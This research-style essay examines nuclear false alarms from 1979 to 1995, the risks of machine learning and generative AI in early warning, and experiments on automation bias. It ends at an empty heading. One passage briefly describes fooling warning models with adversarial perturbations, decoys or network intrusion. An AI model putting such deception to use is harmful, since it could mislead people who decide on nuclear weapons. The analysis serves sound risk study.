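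Shared causes are easy to find. The faults of November 1979 and June 1980 both arose in NORAD equipment downstream of the sensors. A rocket launched for a harmless purpose is another shared cause, since satellite and radar would both detect it correctly. In 1995 Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Barrett and colleagues treat that incident as roughly equivalent to an American missile attack conference at which the leaders decided not to fire.

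AI could create a new shared cause of error if a single model fused the data from both sensors. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails, and identify a missile faster. But a model might learn from thousands of simulated attacks that a radar track always follows a hot plume. Given a false plume, it might then classify faint radar clutter as the expected track. Officers would have one confident verdict where two separate systems would have disagreed. Two models would not fully solve the problem if both had learned from the same flawed simulation.

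Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find signs that China is moving in this direction. Chinese military researchers have published work on using machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into a single identification of a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom argue that this makes it harder to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor, and that officers short of time may rely on the combined result instead of waiting for two systems to agree. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the writers worried mainly about missed attacks.

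This evidence comes from research papers and official writings, not from the warning system itself. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot be very confident about how China's system works. Fused data might play only an advisory role. They suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that China had kept the safeguard. The United States faces the same design choice with the combined threat picture that the Pentagon asked industry for in 2026.

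### What machine learning adds

Older warning software compares measurements with rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. This matters less for detecting launches, because armed forces have recorded many test launches and space launches from which a model can learn what a rocket plume looks like. Predicting that a country is about to attack is far harder. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) notes that there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of an imminent first strike. A country preparing to strike first might also look much like one that fears a strike and is getting ready to respond.

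Engineers can fill the gap with invented examples. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) describes adding artificial targets to recordings of real noise as standard practice. In its own method, half the training examples contain a target. This is a sensible way to teach a detector to recognise targets, but it can make the detector's confidence misleading. Suppose a model trained on such data reports an attack with 99.9% confidence, and this figure is accurate for the training examples. Because half of those examples contain a target, the evidence favours an attack by 999 to 1. If the real probability of an attack was one in a million before the report, it is still only about one in a thousand afterwards. Engineers could correct the model's figure if they knew the true base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear war.

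Real examples have their own problem, because the people who label them tend to overlook rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment, unrelated to missiles, on models that learned from human labels. The models missed more targets when targets made up 20% of the reference cases than when they made up half, and they raised slightly fewer false alarms. In one comparison the models missed 24% of targets, a little better than the 28% missing from the labels they had learned from, but their confidence scores were consistently less accurate than those of the labels. A warning model with the same weakness would miss launches. Its designers would probably loosen the threshold, which would bring back the false alarms.

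Models can also fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston but might not work in Germany or Russia. They are less worried about predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, and a better model might cope with more kinds of unfamiliar input, but engineers still have no real attack to test it on. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that peacetime data differ from data in a crisis. A model could perform well for years and then become unreliable in a crisis, when an attack is more likely and people are more tempted to believe an alarm.

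An adversary could produce the unfamiliar input on purpose. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and a decoy or a computer network intrusion might do the same to a warning model. A state would rarely want a nuclear-armed rival to believe it was attacking, but a terrorist group might want one nuclear power to believe another was. Barrett and colleagues include in their model a terrorist nuclear explosion that one power mistakes for an attack by the other. A deception might not need to imitate a missile, because blinding a sensor could also add to the evidence for an attack. Their appendix cites Blair as saying that NORAD was prepared in a crisis to count the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack.

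Messmer also notes that neural networks are hard to explain and may not reach the same decision twice, whereas rule-based systems are consistent. But failures in the older equipment could also be hard to explain. The National Security Archive recounts that NORAD's commander admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, and that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the chip suspected in June 1980 did not fail again when tested. Neural networks make unexplained results more common, because even when a model is working normally, people may be unable to tell why it classified a plume as a missile.

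Generative models, which produce text and other content, can also make errors that are unusually hard to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists "confabulations", false statements that a model presents confidently, among the risks of using AI in early warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly warns of false conclusions that appear accurate. Hart and Goldwater found that the false missile counts of June 1980 changed at random and differed between command posts, which helped officers to recognise a fault. A generative model could give every command post the same false count, with a well-written explanation of why it was correct.

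## What people did when warning computers were wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that a warning of one is almost certainly false, but the officer on duty still has to decide how to respond. Declassified memos record, in places minute by minute, how American officers responded to false warnings in November 1979 and June 1980. The evidence on the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is much thinner and comes mostly from one man's recollections. Nobody fired a missile in any of these incidents, but in the American ones people acted on the false data, and some kept doing so after everyone had stopped believing it.

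### A test attack on live screens, 9 November 1979

In 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing got into NORAD's live computer system and ran for three minutes. Screens showed about 1,400 missiles, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The best contemporary account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

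Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference at the same time. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed features of the warning that a real mass attack could not have produced. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. The conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, so nobody convened a missile attack conference.

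The officers could do this because they also received data directly from some of the sensors, without it passing through the NORAD computer that had gone wrong. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the agreement between the screens was very weak evidence of an attack, because one computer had supplied the false picture to all of them.

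According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president or the defence secretary on board. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, attributed the fighters' launch to an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found there had been no earlier alert.

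Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces responded too. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's memo is probably the better evidence. He had a motive to reassure the president, but the memo was secret, was written within two weeks of the false alarm, and described something Carter's staff could check. Missile crews may have received a preliminary warning without a formal change of alert, which would explain part of the disagreement.

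Sources disagree about what NORAD itself concluded. According to a 2020 National Security Archive headline, NORAD decided eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". Read literally, this means NORAD judged the attack real about two minutes after the conference had dismissed it. A short Air Force history entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives the same time but reports that NORAD was then confident *no* strategic attack was under way. The word "no" probably dropped out somewhere between the original record and the headline. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart afterwards that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. The conference may have reached its judgement at six minutes, before NORAD issued a formal one at eight, or the two accounts may count from different events.

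Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer. He also told Carter that it could not happen again, since nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds. After a review board had spent four months on the case, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

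The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that nobody had told him or his defence secretary about the alert at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been, but a government has good reason to worry when its rival's computers wrongly show it launching an attack.

### Which night was the 3 a.m. call?

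The best-known story about these alarms may be from a different date. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, tells it in his memoirs as he heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, woke him at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called the president. Odom called back and said there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to report that other warning systems showed no launches.

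The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call on 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits most of the other details. The June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, and the screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. The November alarm lasted eight minutes at most, which is hardly long enough for three telephone calls. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a third night, 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon rang Odom about a single missile off Oregon and he wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he had left. Gates or Brzezinski may have combined several incidents.

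June seems more likely, and that would make the story more worrying, because the command posts had already decided that the data were false by the time the Pentagon brought senior people into the conference. Brzezinski may have been about to tell the president of an attack that NORAD had ruled out several times.

### How a chip put 2s in place of zeros, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the machine that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200". The computers that analysed the sensor data were working properly.

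Brown's next report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), explains that NORAD was slow to find the fault because its own screens received their data by another route and never showed a false missile. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. So NORAD's officers, who had the fullest information, could not see what was alarming their colleagues.

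A minor false alarm had occurred on 28 May, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and those at the reserve centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The only response was a technical investigation.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs the 3 June alarm from the Senate report, Brown's memo and other Pentagon and NORAD papers. The sources differ on some details, and the times below are approximate and given in Washington time.

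| Time (a.m.) | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Its staff telephone NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reports all clear |
| 2:29 | Strategic Air Command's screen clears at about this time | Crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
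| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles, all shown as already landed | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
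| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers had good evidence against the computer throughout. Brown wrote that the satellite and radar readings appeared on the same boards as the false missile counts, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The erratic missile counts were another clue. At one point the display showed that 220 nuclear missiles had already landed on the United States, but everyone was still on the telephone, which was some evidence that the display was wrong.

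Closing the conference still took 32 minutes. NORAD had told the others by telephone at 2:25 that there was no attack (only Hart and Goldwater mention this call), and it repeated this at 2:28 and 2:40. Podvig cannot see how the formal "no" at 2:54 differed from NORAD's earlier statements, or why anyone raised the conference to a higher level at 2:49, when every command post had already concluded that the data were wrong.

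Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer at the Pentagon called the higher level of conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this too generous, though an officer who has alarmed several headquarters may well want senior people to hear the all-clear. But the conference also triggered the launch of Pacific Command's airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. The president's emergency aircraft near Washington had also taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defence secretary, a senior watch officer told its crew to wait because the missiles had by then disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

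After 3 June, technicians installed software to catch the error if it came back. They also returned the computers to their earlier configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and locate it. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's screen showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020.

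Two minutes after the first false display, Strategic Air Command sounded the alarm again and crews started their engines. NORAD gave its formal "no" about ninety seconds later, and the Pentagon closed its conference within four minutes of the start. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 13 minutes after that. The fact sheet, written before this second alarm, had already announced a special voice line between the centres so that officers could override a false display by talking to each other. The line was to stay open until a review of the system was complete.

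The official explanation may also be incomplete. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the count of 6 missiles at the Pentagon on 6 June or the count of 9,000 in Maryland on 28 May.

### The order to start the bombers

Strategic Air Command's officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack, so he could send crews running to their aircraft even if he suspected that the warning was false. Brown told Carter that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Speed mattered because missiles fired from a submarine off the coast might destroy a bomber base within minutes, and only aircraft with crews aboard and engines running had much chance of getting away.

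Hart and Goldwater defended the rule as prudent. A bomber that has started its engines can shut them down again, and sending it to attack would have required many more decisions by senior civilians and officers. Podvig accepts this for 3 June, with some hesitation. He finds it much harder to justify the alarm on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing false messages, or the 13 minutes that followed the end of the conference.

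The risk of such a precaution depends partly on how an adversary who sees it reacts. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, respond with one of their own and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official said he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one, but he could not promise that it was.

After the June alarms, the command changed the rule. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data arriving directly from the sensors. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), describes the new rule slightly differently, saying that the bombers would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data confirmed it. Either version would have kept the crews in their barracks on both days. Neither needed new equipment, because the command already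 had evidence against the number on the screen, but the old rule had allowed it to act on that number alone.

### Sunlight on high clouds, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had just put a new infrared satellite system into service to extend its warning of an American attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the satellite warning centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid.

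Forden and colleagues reconstructed the error in detail. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, and viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, along the rim of the Earth. The design was clever because a rising missile appears against black space from that angle. Also, at the wavelengths the sensor uses, the long stretch of air between the satellite and the ground absorbs most of the sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds.

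But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds, above most of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight, could then have reflected it into the sensor. As one cloud after another caught the light, the computer would have counted each as a launch. The role of the clouds is a guess. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with a very different view of the same fields, as one would expect if the guess was right.

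According to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, more than 30 computer checks had confirmed the reported attack, and Petrov had less than ten minutes to judge whether it was real. If all those checks used data from the same satellite, they would have tested how the computers processed the data, but not whether the satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles.

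Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alarm:

- He expected an American first strike to be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles.
- He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new.
- Ground radar did not confirm the launches, and he knew the radar to be more reliable.

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Radar could detect missiles only once they had climbed above the horizon, well after launch, so its screens would have been empty for the first several minutes of a real attack too. The small number of missiles, five, was better evidence of a false alarm, but that reasoning depended on a belief about American plans, and a real attack might conceivably begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or command posts. Petrov's distrust of a new machine was probably his soundest reason. None of this proved that the alarm was false,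 and the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) suggests that he knew it. He said in that interview that he had no time to think about starting a world war, because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

What Petrov did next is also uncertain. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors. In the Los Angeles Times interview, he said he told his commander that the system was giving false information. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled people there calling him for more information. These accounts are compatible if he refused to confirm an attack but did report a false alarm.

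Podvig, who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, admires what Petrov did but thinks he did not prevent a nuclear war. In his account, Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. During the 1980s they were moving towards launching while an attack was still arriving, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The popular story assumes instead that the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles on a warning alone.

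At least three levels of command also stood between Petrov's centre and any decision: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that someone at one of those levels would have recognised the alarm as false. If nobody had, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate.

Bruce Blair's view that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy is hard to reconcile with this, and the Soviet records that could settle the matter are mostly closed. Podvig makes a strong case that one officer's report could not have launched missiles, but he is less reassuring about what would have followed a preliminary command. A Soviet fighter had already shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people, and American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing for war and drawn its own conclusions.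 Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes Petrov as saying in 2004, "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism."

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

In 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket, launched to study the northern lights, but at their resolution it looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Its path could also have suited a high-altitude explosion meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm, and Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before standing down. Some Western analysts consider this a near-failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts answer that the system worked. Moscow has never released the official details. Forden and colleagues argue that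 satellites watching the American missile fields almost certainly showed the leadership that no land-based missiles were coming, but that Russia had no comparable way to rule out an attack from submarines.

### Did the people work, or did the checklist win?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. They said the electronics had produced false information, but the human part of the system "correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". Brown had said much the same about November 1979.

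Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same documents. He concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything. Officers could see that the sensors showed nothing, but they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their procedures specified what to do when numbers appeared. He writes that "it is too easy for the checklist to prevail". The checklists had no step for an officer who didn't trust the machine, and nobody seems to have felt free to depart from them.

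The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Hart and Goldwater looked for an irreversible act and found none, while Podvig found that people who knew the warning was false stopped responding to it only very late.

The best argument for the senators' view is that closing a conference slowly is not dangerous in itself. If everyone on the call had done nothing, no missile would have launched, because a launch required a deliberate order from the president. The checklists pushed officers towards protecting their forces, not using them. The best argument for Podvig's view is that officers following procedure still put crews in bombers twice in four days, even though the equipment failed in an obvious way and NORAD kept contradicting it.

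Podvig also asks how the same officers would have coped if the display had shown a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of digits. In 1980 they could call NORAD, where people knew what the sensors had detected. A call would help much less if nobody on the other end knew how the program had reached its assessment.

Officials at the time also worried about missing a real attack. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have handled a real attack that came right after it. Podvig sees this concern as part of the problem, because officers who have learned to treat even a nonsensical display as a possible enemy trick will find it hard to dismiss one.

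Odom wanted to change more than the checklists. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (Odom), he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that the president could choose when to respond and not be limited to the five or ten minutes that NORAD could offer. If the president did not have to decide in those minutes, a false warning would matter far less, however the people watching the screens reacted to it.

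### How much five harmless outcomes prove

None of the alarms of 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, 26 September 1983 and 25 January 1995 led to a launch, but five cases are very little evidence of how likely a launch was. If each such alarm had a one in twenty chance of leading to a launch, all five would still end without one about 77% of the time (0.95^5). If the chance were one in a thousand, the figure would be about 99.5%. Someone who initially thought the two chances equally likely would end up only 56% confident in the lower one. It would take 59 harmless alarms in a row to reject the higher chance at the usual 5% level.

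The five are not a fair sample either. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems. Officers doubted that warning from the start, because the radar was among the last sensors that would detect a real attack and the earlier ones had found nothing. Very few people outside government knew of such incidents until archives released the papers decades later. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980, and many Soviet and Russian alarms may never have been described in public. Archives also cannot correct for survivorship bias, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, few historians might be left to record it.

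The details are more informative than the count, and they make an accidental launch in June 1980 look very unlikely, probably much less likely than one in twenty, because so many people had such clear evidence against the computer. But the evidence was clear partly through luck. Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier during a period of serious tension, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. Such a test was plausible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in training, and the unusual threat fan of one of them had been enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the exercise and the fault had coincided, the satellites would have been reporting real launches while the screens showed false ones, and the officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the computer.

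A few cases can show that something is possible, even if they reveal little about how often it happens. A faulty chip that only corrupted zeros led armed forces to prepare for nuclear war, so people can act on a machine's mistakes even when the machine has no intelligence. The people who could compare the chip's output with other information caught the error each time.

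## Experiments on trusting and distrusting machine advice

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check direct sensor data and telephone colleagues who had more. How people respond to bad machine advice when they have little other information is less clear. Researchers can test this by giving volunteers wrong advice and counting how many follow it. In some experiments most people deferred to a machine whose advice was guesswork, while in others soldiers hardly used the machine at all.

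### How much trust is too much?

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, and these errors of commission can be deadly. In 2003, faults in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, as when a radar operator stops watching the raw signal and misses an aircraft that the software has not flagged. In nuclear warning, an error of commission could start a war by mistake, while an error of omission would usually mean missing a real attack. An omission could also help to start an accidental war if operators missed a computer fault because no alert reported it.

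Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when that advice is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They also point out that curing either algorithm aversion or over-reliance does not automatically produce the other, so a person can be free of both.

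Changing one's mind after hearing advice is not a mistake in itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person thinks one of them is right with probability c. An adviser disagrees. The person believes this adviser is right with probability a, and that the adviser's errors have nothing to do with the person's own. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person's first answer is right become

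c ÷ (1 − c) × (1 − a) ÷ a

These odds fall below even whenever a is greater than c, so someone who only wants the right answer should switch if the adviser's accuracy seems higher than their own confidence. If they think the adviser is right 70% of the time, a person who was 55% sure of their first answer should now give it a 34% chance and switch, while a person who was 95% sure should give it an 89% chance and keep it.

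Calibrated trust therefore requires a realistic view of the machine's accuracy and of one's own. The formula covers only what to believe, while the decision to act also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A president who thinks an attack is 67% likely may still have good reasons to wait.

### Why people defer to machines

One explanation is that deferring to a machine saves effort. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers" who take mental shortcuts where they can. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that a ready-made answer is a very convenient shortcut.

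People may also rely too much on a machine because they believe it is better than they are. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments with a biased AI assistant and attributes over-reliance both to this belief and to saved effort. In one, people who had worked with the assistant kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and extended the same bias to ambiguous cases it had not helped them with. This is worrying for anyone who expects human judgement to act as an independent check. An analyst who learned to read satellite images with a flawed program might repeat its errors even without looking at its output.

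A third explanation is that monitoring lapses after a run of successes. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) describes a study in which volunteers imagined leaving their cat with a feeding robot while on holiday. They could ring to check that the cat had eaten, but only by missing a jungle trip. After several successful feedings the robot failed, and anyone who had skipped the call would not have known. The scenario is very different from nuclear decision-making, but checking always means giving something up, and every success makes it seem less worthwhile. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

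Dobos and colleagues add a less familiar cause, "moral buffering". People may find it easier to live with a decision that goes badly if a machine recommended it.

These causes have different implications for nuclear warning. People who defer mainly to save effort would probably become much more careful when millions of lives are at stake, but those who defer to share the blame might defer more. Belief in the machine's superiority should grow as machines improve, and monitoring should lapse further the longer a system runs without a visible failure.

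Earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite also found that people become more suspicious of an algorithm after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. And people tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar source.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found some of the highest rates. Their volunteers played drone operators for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images in turn, each for 650 milliseconds, with marks showing whether a place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had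 reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory version reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. They changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

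The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of online disagreements with a humanoid that used gestures and facial expressions, and in 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more, and people who rated it higher changed their answers more often.

By the formula above, much of this switching was reasonable given what the volunteers believed. They were only about 55% sure of their first answers, and in the online version they rated the robot as clearly better at the task than they were. Their mistake was to believe it was competent without any evidence. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not find out that it was guessing. Even a simulated killing made them a little more careful, since they were somewhat more reluctant to change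 "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read whether this adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

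The probability that people changed their answers after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the statistical model, it was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at its peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too readily, and experts have learned when to question it.

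This is a plausible reading, but the curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak could partly reflect useful trust. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison of accuracy among people who had done badly in practice. Those with more AI background made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top of the scale also had very few experts, since only 25 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

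Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most people therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

### West Point cadets and three ways of counting

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds and civilians in 143 of 1,592.

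That gives 3.9% and 9.0%. These rates are low partly because the totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have played about 524 with advice, which is close to 516. The paper's statistical model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice score, and gives rates about twice as high.

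Even these rates include people who had made the same mistake as the machine before hearing from it, and so had nothing to switch. A more informative rate would be how often wrong advice overturned a *right* answer. The paper does not report this, so the last row of this table gives a rough estimate. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. The estimate assumes that each group did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, though the practice rounds had no time limit.

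| Rounds counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easy rounds with wrong AI advice (statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easy rounds where wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The estimates in the last row are the most comparable to the 58% and 67% that Holbrook and colleagues found, because both cover only disagreements. On this comparison, the civilians look fairly similar to the drone volunteers, while the cadets still look much more resistant.

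The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. The paper reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages are also shares of all rounds, including those with wrong advice. If about half the advice was right, cadets had roughly 258 rounds with right advice and "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89%. Cadets who were usually right on their own are very unlikely to have turned down correct advice that often. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it, because "following" advice meant switching answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that people distrust machines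 too much, though it is decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians do.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets do better, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. But in the statistical model, background in AI did not predict who made errors, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

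The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did received a little extra course credit. The cadets were students, so the results may not hold for serving officers. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

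### A recommendation to strike first

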